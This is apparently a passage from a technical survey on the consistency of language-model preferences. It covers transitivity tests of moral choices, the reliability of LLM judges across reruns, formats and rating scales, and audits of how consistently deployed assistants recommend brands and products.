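| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
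| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The weak form held in 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of the 12 for GPT-5.2. This 60% pass rate is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues describe the transitive structure as partial and unstable. A set fails if any three principles form a cycle. The 21 pairs in a set can be decided in about 2.1 million ways, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking of the seven principles, so random choices would pass 0.24% of the time.

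The more serious problem is that reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. A model with a strong position bias can pass the weak test in each order separately, as in the exam-question study, so some of the 36 passes may be weak evidence about moral principles.

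When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. They all ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on these averages, although it had failed that test in every individual set. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact because the averages appear to have a structure that the separate sets lack.

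That criticism applies better to averaging over different descriptions than to averaging over presentation orders. Swapping the order of two descriptions leaves the moral question unchanged, so averaging over orders removes an irrelevant influence, whereas replacing the descriptions changes what the model is judging. A model can reasonably judge a serious betrayal worse than a minor injury and a serious injury worse than a minor betrayal. The agreement between models may also reflect severity, because human raters judged the physical harms more severe than the acts of disloyalty in all six sets. Averaging only the two orders within each set would show whether the instability comes from position or from the descriptions.

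### Why the verdicts differ

Close options can make a model with one ranking look inconsistent. If its answers are independent and each follows the ranking 99% of the time, 1% of trios form a cycle, but at 60% the figure rises to 24%. An experiment that includes an asteroid impact will contain many easy comparisons, while moral violations of similar severity are harder to rank. The low rate of cycles in the film choices is more informative because it was below the rate that a fitted Bradley–Terry model predicted.

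The test result also depends on the null model, which specifies what choices should look like if a language model has one ranking. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time. These rates are inconsistent with a random utility model with equal noise, but the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows them. Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy the strong form of stochastic transitivity. That is true under their definition, which assumes the same noise distribution for every item, but not when some items have noisier utilities than others. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the rates would be harder to explain, since the Thurstonian model requires at least 70%, the lower of the other two rates.

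The two 2026 studies of mixtures also used different standards. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, and none could for 47 of their 60 sets. The five-part Bradley–Terry mixture is a special case of the mixtures they tested, so it could not have reproduced those sets either. It might still have predicted them better than a single ranking did, which would make it a useful approximation but not a correct account of how the model chooses.

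### Coherent choices and free answers

All these tests concern choices between supplied options. A model's choices may be coherent under one way of asking and still disagree with its answers under another, as with the film wordings. The attempt to fit one dollar value to each flight or hotel tested coherence more broadly because it combined different types of question.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they estimated from a model's pairwise choices with its free answers. In one example, they asked which painting from a museum in Boston the model would save from a fire, without listing the paintings. They then checked whether its answer was the option with the highest utility. The largest models gave the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 37% of the time.

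This is evidence that the framings are connected. Recall, sampling and near-ties could each explain some of the remaining disagreement. When two paintings have almost equal utilities, naming the lower-ranked one still counts as a complete miss.

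## Repeated and reformatted verdicts by LLM judges

LLM judges are usually asked to assess quality rather than to say what they like. Developers use their verdicts to rank models and train new ones, often after asking for each verdict only once. If a judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt again, some of the disagreement between its scores and its choices is noise.

### The same prompt sent again

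In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open models three times on every item, with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, a benchmark of news summaries, the models judged whether each summary was factually consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, they chose which of two chatbots had answered better or judged the two tied.

The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement.

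| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If a judge calls 95% of summaries consistent, two unrelated runs will agree on 90.5% of them, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for 61% of the conversations. If the verdicts on the rest all split two to one, two runs agreed about 74% of the time on average.

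A judge's scores also vary between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges each score the same answers ten times at temperature 0.7. The most stable judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40% to 50% of the time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used more repetitions on fewer items. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its majority verdict for the question. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality, but most of the disagreement came from a minority of questions. On half the questions, no more than 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 6% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's majority verdict,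 but each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% did.

About one verdict in seven differs from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. Yagubyan concludes that this is the share of verdicts that would change on a rerun, but that share is higher. If a judge splits 86–14 on a question, two runs disagree 24% of the time.

The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. This figure compares majorities, while the 86% compares single verdicts with a majority, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure how much the choice of judge matters. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

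### Why verdicts vary at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the average dissent rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation can remain because computers round intermediate results, so a total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

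The number of requests a provider's servers process together can change how the software groups the numbers it adds, which can shift token probabilities. Most of these shifts don't change the answer, but one can when "A" and "B" are almost equally likely. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, a single changed word can also lead to a different verdict.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to this kind of effect, but the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, which could have caused it too. If GPT-4.1-mini always picked the first answer, its verdicts would split about evenly even if every calculation were exact. The paper reports a 50% dissent rate on one question at temperature 0, which fits this pattern. Shuffling may also account for some of the dissent at temperature 1. Repeating each comparison in one fixed order would separate the effect of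 position from the effect of the servers.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's main evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, and Yagubyan describes A as the answer shown first. But Yagubyan also says that the order was random and that GPT-4o-mini wrote answer A, so it may have favoured its own writing.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's results give little support to their warning that turning off sampling makes a judge less accurate. On SummaC, accuracy against human labels was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower without sampling than in an average sampled run, while the sampled runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.1 points.

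### Scores and pairwise verdicts on the same answers

Changing the format can affect a judge's verdicts much more than repeating the same prompt. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judge how well answers followed formatting instructions, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. In one test, both answers in a pair followed every instruction, but one was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

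A second test used ordinary MT-Bench answers. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately.

These switches do not show that the new verdicts were wrong. A more confident explanation may be a better one, and o3-mini may have made the text clearer while changing its tone. A neutral rewrite by the same model would show how many switches come from rewriting in general. Scores on a coarse scale may also stay the same because a difference is too small to register.

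Tripathi and colleagues addressed the last problem by comparing answers that followed all three formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or all of them. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B could usually identify the better answer, whether they compared the answers directly or scored them. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the models' accuracy in direct comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but had little effect on their scores. The scores were therefore both stable and useful in this test, at least for a criterion that a program can check.

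Yagubyan also compared scores with pairwise verdicts and reports a "paradox" in which the judges picked winners although their scores for the two answers were statistically indistinguishable. But the test measured whether answer A scored higher than answer B across all 29 questions, so if a judge clearly preferred A on about half of them and B on the rest, the differences would cancel out.

The differences on individual questions were small but probably not all noise. The average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so with 50 scores per answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. An answer can win consistently with only a slightly higher average score, particularly when most scores are close to the top of the scale.

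*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' scores from 1 to 5 with their pairwise verdicts, on answers to 580 questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The two conflicted for 23% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 28% with GPT-4o, and 37% with Llama 3.2 3B. A pair counted as a conflict if the answer with the lower score won the comparison, if the scores were equal but one answer won, or if the scores differed but the comparison was a tie.

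If all three count as conflicts, the result depends heavily on how often each format produces ties. Most of the equally good pairs in Tripathi and colleagues' test would then be conflicts, although a judge that scores both answers 6 and then picks one has not reversed itself. Counting only the pairs where the two formats produce opposite winners would better show whether scoring would lead to a different recommendation.

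### Finer rating scales

When Wang and colleagues replaced the judges' five-point scale with a 100-point scale, conflicts fell from 28% to 24% of pairs for GPT-4o and from 23% to 18% for Llama 3.1 70B. They argue that the judges could detect differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

Girrbach and colleagues compared five- and ten-point scales on pairs of answers for which GPT-4's preference was known. The table shows how often the higher score agreed with GPT-4. The last column assumes a coin toss settles every tie.

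| Judge | Scale | Agrees with GPT-4 | Tie | Disagrees | Agrees after coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 75% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 61% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% | 63% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51% |

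For InternLM, the finer scale was no better than breaking ties at random. It doubled the number of correct choices but more than doubled the number of wrong ones. Across all 12 judges, moving to ten points reduced ties from 53% to 36% of pairs, but agreement with ties broken at random rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%, though Llama 3 70B gained more than most. A finer scale can therefore make scores conflict less often with pairwise verdicts without making them much better at identifying the preferred answer.

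### Looking inside the model

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the source of format effects inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They propose that a shared group of components, the "latent evaluator", forms a judgment, and that separate "task formatters" turn it into a rating or a yes/no answer. If so, a model could judge a text the same way in both formats and still give conflicting answers.

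In their opening example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether the descriptions were similar. This is a weak example of a conflict, because 3 is the middle of the scale and a model could reasonably answer "Yes" only for scores of 4 or higher.

To find the components, the researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that called for different ratings and estimated which internal connections produced the difference. They repeated this with yes/no or other category questions about the same texts. Components that mattered in both formats made up the evaluator, and those that mattered in only one were formatters. For grammar judgments in Gemma 3 12B, they analysed 17 attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Three mattered in both formats, nine only for ratings, and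 five only for yes/no answers.

The tasks were judging grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of two sentences, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the quality of model answers in RewardBench. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections reproduced nearly all of the difference in ratings.

Feldhus and colleagues then switched off the evaluator by setting its output to zero. Ratings collapsed, while general knowledge usually suffered less than when they switched off an equally large random set of components. For the smallest models, this comparison is weak evidence of a specialised evaluator. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78% to 48% on clinical questions, which looks selective only because random removals lowered its score to 20%. Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 3 27B provide better evidence, because neither lost more than six points on any of the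 five main knowledge tests. In Gemma 3 12B, the evaluator also seems to be involved in knowledge, since switching it off lowered the clinical score to 18%, compared with 56% after random removals.

The most direct test of the theory was a transplant. The researchers recorded the evaluator's activity while a model processed a prompt that called for a rating of 5. They inserted that activity while the same model answered a category question that called for a negative answer. If the evaluator carries the judgment, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often it did:

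| Model | Grammar | Sentence inference | Similarity | Yelp reviews | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%* | 4% | no result | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

The transplant worked consistently only in Qwen2.5 7B. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures in other models to formatters that cannot use activity from another format, especially when several labels compete for the answer. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activity might itself depend on the format in those cases, which would undermine the theory. They support their explanation with experiments in which adjusting the evaluator's activity along a single direction changed the rating smoothly.

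The successful transplants show that these components can determine the answer in another format, but not why the formats conflict, because the inserted activity came from a prompt that called for a different judgment. The evaluator in Gemma 3 12B also included early components that encode the input, so a transplant may change how the model represents the text as well as how it judges it. A better test would transplant activity between two prompts that ask about the same text in different formats and get conflicting answers. If this made Qwen2.5 7B's yes/no answer agree with its rating, the conflict would originate in the shared components. If the answer stayed the same, the formatters would be the more likely cause.

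### Repeated runs and swapped orders

Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the judge's 50-run majority 87% of the time. About three runs were enough to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%, but the less stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may still be wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared verdicts with human labels on SummaC and found that taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

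Repetition doesn't remove a bias that is present in every run. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y and tends to favour whichever comes first. It chooses X 60% of the time when X comes first, but 20% of the time when Y comes first. On average across the two orders, it chooses Y 60% of the time, but repeating the comparison only with X first would still favour X.

If X always comes first, a single run picks X 60% of the time, the majority of 11 runs picks it 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs picks it 98% of the time. More runs stabilize the verdict that position bias produced. If a developer instead runs the judge 50 times in each order, Y wins about 98% of the time.

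Some developers run the judge once in each order and record a tie if the verdicts differ. In this example, both runs pick Y 32% of the time and X 12% of the time, so 56% of comparisons end in a tie even though the judge favours Y overall. Adding the probabilities from the two orders preserves that preference. X gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and Y gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so Y wins without any sampling.

Wang and colleagues' *TrustJudge* method adds probabilities in this way. They tested transitivity on sets of four answers. A set violated transitivity if, for example, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Adding the probabilities instead of recording ties reduced the share of sets with a violation from 12% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 20% to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this improvement comes from having fewer ties, which caused most of the violations.

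Accuracy against human-checked verdicts also rose, from 79% to 82% for GPT-4o and from 76% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. But this measure counted every tie as wrong when people had preferred one answer, so even replacing ties with random guesses would have raised accuracy.

Swapping the order of two answers can also help diagnose unreliable verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines a measure of how far a judge's verdicts fail to reverse after the swap. The measure captures both random variation and position bias, so a developer also needs to rerun the judge with the order unchanged to know which remedy to use.

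### Score probabilities, several wordings and several judges

When a judge's first token is its score, a developer can read the probability of each possible score and calculate the weighted average. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another has a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5. At temperature 0, both get a 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 4.1. Averaging the scores from endless reruns at temperature 1 would give the same values. If the judge writes its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the average can still vary between runs.

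Probability-based scoring helps some judges more than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, averaging probabilities on a five-point scale reduced conflicts from 23% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 24.4% to 24.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Girrbach and colleagues found that probability-based methods generally matched or beat ordinary ten-point scores at picking the preferred answer, raising average accuracy by up to five points. The methods failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because it didn't follow the prompts they require. A separate predictor trained on Prometheus's internal activity recovered some useful information.

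Averaging verdicts over several wordings should reduce the influence of any one prompt, but only if all the prompts ask for the same judgment. Yagubyan tested only whether the wording matters, not whether averaging helps. Two versions of the judging instructions produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, with 20 runs per version. A 20-run majority matched the 50-run majority about 97% of the time, so chance would probably explain only one of the five changes. The second version also asked for step-by-step evaluation, so it was more than a paraphrase of the first.

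Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Yagubyan recommends panels of judges from different companies but didn't test one. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini both come from OpenAI, so they may share more errors than judges from different companies would.

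### Stable judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two very stable judges with human raters. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
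| Average difference from human score | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

Llama was the more stable of the two judges but agreed less with people. Random variation can't explain the low correlations, because the judges rarely changed their scores and the human raters agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.97). Answer length also explained little of the disagreement.

Combining the two judges would hardly help. Their scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other. If we put both sets of scores on the same scale and average them, the correlation with people is

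(0.275 + 0.340) / √(2 + 2 × 0.531) = 0.35

compared with 0.34 for Qwen alone.

These correlations are a poor guide to current judges. Both judges are small models from 2024, and the answers they scored came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. Half the answers were no longer than 77 characters. Tiwari also doesn't state the judges' temperature, and a low temperature would make scores repeat whether or not they were accurate. Qwen's correlation with people also varied by subject. It was 0.68 for factual questions but only 0.13 for reasoning and for writing.

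Among the larger judges in *Rating Roulette*, those that were more consistent between runs also agreed more with people. On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.24 with human verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 0.39 and Qwen3 0.43, which is also their order from least to most consistent. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but some relationship is likely, because a judge that often contradicts itself can't agree consistently with anyone. A perfectly consistent judge can still disagree with people, for example if it always picks the longer answer.

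People also disagree among themselves, which limits how closely a judge can match them. The human raters on MT-Bench had an alpha of only 0.48 with one another, so Qwen3 was not far behind. In SummEval, a benchmark in which people rate summaries on four criteria, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that agreement between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.25. A judge that matched the experts closely would therefore agree poorly with the crowdworkers, so a developer who wants it to reflect human judgment has to choose which group it should match.

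## Audits of recommendations by deployed assistants

In an audit, researchers send requests to a working product and record the answers. By auditing shopping advice, researchers can study generated recommendations in response to the kinds of requests people make, such as asking for headphones or accounting software. Tests of the model alone can miss part of this behavior, because a deployed assistant may search the web before answering or use the user's location and past conversations.

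The realism of auditing deployed assistants makes the results harder to explain. The search results, the personalisation and the model itself can all change between two identical requests, and the company may not announce a change of model. An audit measures the total variation but usually can't determine how much of it each cause accounts for.

The audits below measure how well assistants' recommendations match each other, which any comparison of recommendations with choices would need as a baseline. They can't show whether recommendations match choices, because the assistants weren't given a set of options to choose from.

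### Lists that almost never repeat

In January 2026, Rand Fishkin of the market research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, published an audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. About 600 volunteers sent them 12 prompts and collected 2,961 answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that volunteers ran each prompt 60 to 100 times on each system. Two answers from ChatGPT or Google to the same prompt listed the same brands less than 1% of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. The Portuguese news site ECO (2026) reports that the rate of identical lists was slightly above 1% for Claude.

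The work was not peer reviewed, and Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that neither researcher is a data scientist. Gumshoe has a commercial interest in showing that brand tracking works, while Fishkin expected to find it pointless.

Exact repetition is a severe test for a long list. Suppose an assistant has five core brands, each of which it names in 90% of answers, and 20 fringe brands, each of which it names in 10%, all independently. The average answer then contains 6.5 brands. Two answers agree on a core brand if both include it or both omit it, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The probability is the same for a fringe brand. Identical lists require agreement on all 25 brands:

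0.82^25 = 0.007

Two answers give identical lists only 0.7% of the time, but they share about four brands on average and have a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.49.

ECO reports that ChatGPT and Claude named only nine Volvo dealers in Los Angeles across 83 answers, but never in the same order twice. If every answer listed all nine, there would be 362,880 possible orders. An assistant that always put the same dealer first and shuffled the other eight would still have a 92% chance of producing no repeats in 83 answers. The lack of repeats is therefore not evidence that the assistants had no favourite.

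How often a brand appeared varied less than the lists did. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* found that some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60% to 90% of answers to a request. Lists were more stable in categories with few options than in large ones such as novels. Google's 99 answers about science fiction contained 211 different recommendations.

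Fishkin concludes that tools reporting a brand's "ranking position in AI" are worthless. That is fair for a position taken from one answer, but an average position over 100 answers could be fairly stable even if no two lists matched, so the rate of identical lists is not enough to judge these tools.

The volunteers used their normal settings, so personalisation and differences between versions of each product may have added to the variation. This experiment can't separate chance from differences between users, although Search Engine Land describes the variation as random by design.

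### Rewording a commercial request

Fishkin and O'Donnell also asked 142 people to write their own prompts about headphones for a relative who travels. Hardly any two prompts were alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. This suggests that wording has little effect on which brands appear, at least for the leading ones.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. They work at a company called Unusual, and their paper criticises other companies' brand-tracking tools. They wrote variants of about 20 requests and ran each one 20 times on GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through the developer APIs with web search on. Some variants made cosmetic changes, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (customer relationship software). Others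 added a constraint, such as a country or the size of the buyer's company.

Answers to cosmetic rewordings of a prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36). The overlap was 0.14 for rewordings that added a constraint, but answers should differ there because the constraint changes the request. When Jack and colleagues reran identical prompts 30 times each, the overlap was 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

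Both figures are based on lists that include a brand only if two language models both judged that the answer recommended it. But the reruns used a separate set of 50 prompts, so differences between the two sets could explain some of the gap. The researchers ran each reworded prompt 20 times, so they could make a better comparison by calculating the rerun overlap for those same prompts.

Some of the cosmetic changes also affect how many brands an answer should contain. "Recommend a CRM" asks for one product, while "compare top CRMs" asks for several. If the first answer recommends two brands and the second recommends six, their overlap can't exceed 2/6, or 0.33, even if the longer list includes both brands from the shorter one. The gap is large enough that wording probably affects the recommendations, as it did in the controlled choices between two options, but 0.29 may exaggerate how much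 the model's preferences change.

Jack and colleagues also say that rewording a prompt changes the list more than sending the same prompt to the other company's model. The evidence doesn't support this, because the overlap between the two models' lists, 0.33, is well within the confidence interval for cosmetic rewordings.

Web search is a plausible cause of the instability, because a small change in the request can bring up different pages and therefore different brands. The rerun figures give this explanation only partial support:

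| Overlap between reruns | GPT-5.4 Mini, low reasoning | GPT-5.4 Mini, high reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended brands | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Websites found | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Claude found more stable sets of websites and gave more stable recommendations than GPT-5.4 Mini. With more reasoning, the sets of websites Claude found became more stable, but its recommendations did not. Jack and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the setting with the most stable websites also had the most stable recommendations.

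Their low overlap is compatible with the headphone results. If four leading brands each appeared in two-thirds of answers and 33 others each appeared in 10%, two answers of about six brands each would share 2.1 on average, an overlap of only about 0.21. Each leading brand would appear fairly consistently, even though two complete lists would contain mostly different names.

### Products named by ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews

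Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, removed much of the personalisation by sending each chatbot request from a logged-out session with a fresh browser profile and no earlier conversation. They took 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots and sent each one three times, typically about two hours apart, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search, which shows summaries called AI Overviews with some results. All requests came from the Netherlands in September 2026.

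Whether an answer named any product or brand was fairly stable. The three repeats disagreed on this for 11% to 13% of questions. Any two repeats disagreed about 8% of the time, because when one repeat differs, the other two still agree. Across the three systems, 84% of answers named a product. If every answer had an independent 84% chance of doing so, the three repeats would disagree for 40% of questions. The actual rate was much lower because some questions consistently led to product names and others consistently didn't.

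The products themselves changed much more. The first two rows below cover only answers that named a product or brand.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Overlap of products between repeats | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

ChatGPT's lists overlapped with each other about as much as they overlapped with the lists in AI Overviews. This shows that lists can vary widely without a user's history, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's random sampling. The websites shown with ChatGPT's answers also changed, with an average overlap of 0.26 between repeats. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues couldn't verify which model the logged-out version of ChatGPT used, or whether it was the same model each time.

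The overlaps are also lower bounds, because "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" counted as different products. If two answers each list five phones and share four, their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If the names of two of those four are written differently in the two answers, the measured overlap falls to 2/8, or 0.25. ChatGPT's 0.18 could therefore reflect both inconsistent recommendations and inconsistent naming.

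A more direct measure of preference would be how often the assistant gives the same product as its first choice. The researchers recorded whether each answer called any product the best, and repeated answers differed on this for 27% to 40% of questions. But three answers that each called a different phone the best would count as agreement.

### A brand study with much higher overlap

In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 250 questions about five industries to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro, five times each. The overlap between runs was 0.79 to 0.84.

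These lists contain only brands that Żatuchin had chosen in advance, ten per industry. Suppose two answers each name eight brands and share four, for an overlap of 4/12, or 0.33. If only the four shared brands, of these twelve, are on Żatuchin's list, the measured overlap is 1. The omitted brands aren't always noise. Every answer to one question about quick grocery and retail delivery named Instacart, which wasn't on the list.

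The questions also made agreement easier. Fifty-five of the 250 named at least one of the chosen brands, mostly in comparisons between two, and an answer to such a question will normally repeat those names. All the systems ran through their APIs at a low temperature of 0.3, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had no web search. These are the main differences between the three sets of results:

| | What counts as a match | Access | Overlap between reruns |
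|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin | One of ten chosen brands | API, mostly without web search | 0.79–0.84 |
| Jack and colleagues | A brand that two models agree the answer recommends | API with web search | 0.50–0.61 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Any product or brand, by its exact name | Public website, logged out | 0.18–0.42 |

The measures get stricter down the table, and the systems get closer to what users see. The models and questions also differ, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the drop from 0.8 to 0.2. Applying all three measures to the same saved answers would show how much the choice of measure alone affects the result.

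Even under these favourable conditions, the most-named brand wasn't always the same. Żatuchin compared three of the runs with the other two and found that both sets had the same most-named brand for 88% of questions with Gemini and 78% with GPT-5.2 and Perplexity.

Żatuchin repeated the collection in September to look for changes since February. The sets of brands from the two months overlapped by 0.89 for GPT-5.2, 0.88 for Gemini and 0.67 for Perplexity. The first two figures are higher than the overlap between runs on the same dates, which suggests that they come from sets pooled over several runs and are therefore weak evidence that individual answers barely changed. Perplexity's answers also became about a third shorter. A silent update is one possible explanation, but a different search setting is another, because the February setting is unknown.

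### How many runs an audit needs

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for repeating a prompt and analysing the answers. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product. The paper's first version gave fixed numbers of runs and listed 15 as enough for good reliability. Żatuchin withdrew these numbers after finding that the calculations had used synthetic data instead of the collected answers.

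The corrected protocol starts with a pilot. It divides the variation in a measurement into differences between prompts and noise between runs of the same prompt. If their variances are V and E, the reliability of an average over n runs is

reliability = V / (V + E/n)

A reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variation in the averages reflects real differences between prompts. Setting the formula equal to 0.80 gives n = 4 × E/V.

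For Żatuchin's 250 industry questions, V was 0.414 and E was 0.080, so a single run per question was enough. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the same formula gave an estimate of 56 runs, but this was so uncertain that it had no upper limit. Gemini named similar numbers of brands in response to the five versions, so there was little real difference to detect. An audit of the same assistant can therefore require one run or dozens, depending on what the auditor compares.

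But these calculations measure only how many brands an answer names, on a logarithmic scale. Two answers that each name five brands count as identical even if they have no brands in common. One run may be enough to learn that a question usually produces a long list, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular brand will be on it.

Detecting a difference between two prompts can require more runs than one would expect from the reliability figures. In Żatuchin's simulations, a standard test with five runs of each prompt detected a large difference in the number of brands only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time required 15 to 25 runs of each prompt.

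A seller usually wants to know how often an assistant names one brand. If the brand appears in 30 of 100 independent runs, the approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

or 21% to 39%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 22% to 40%. The table gives Wilson intervals for the same observed rate with fewer or more runs:

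| Runs | Runs that name the brand | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |

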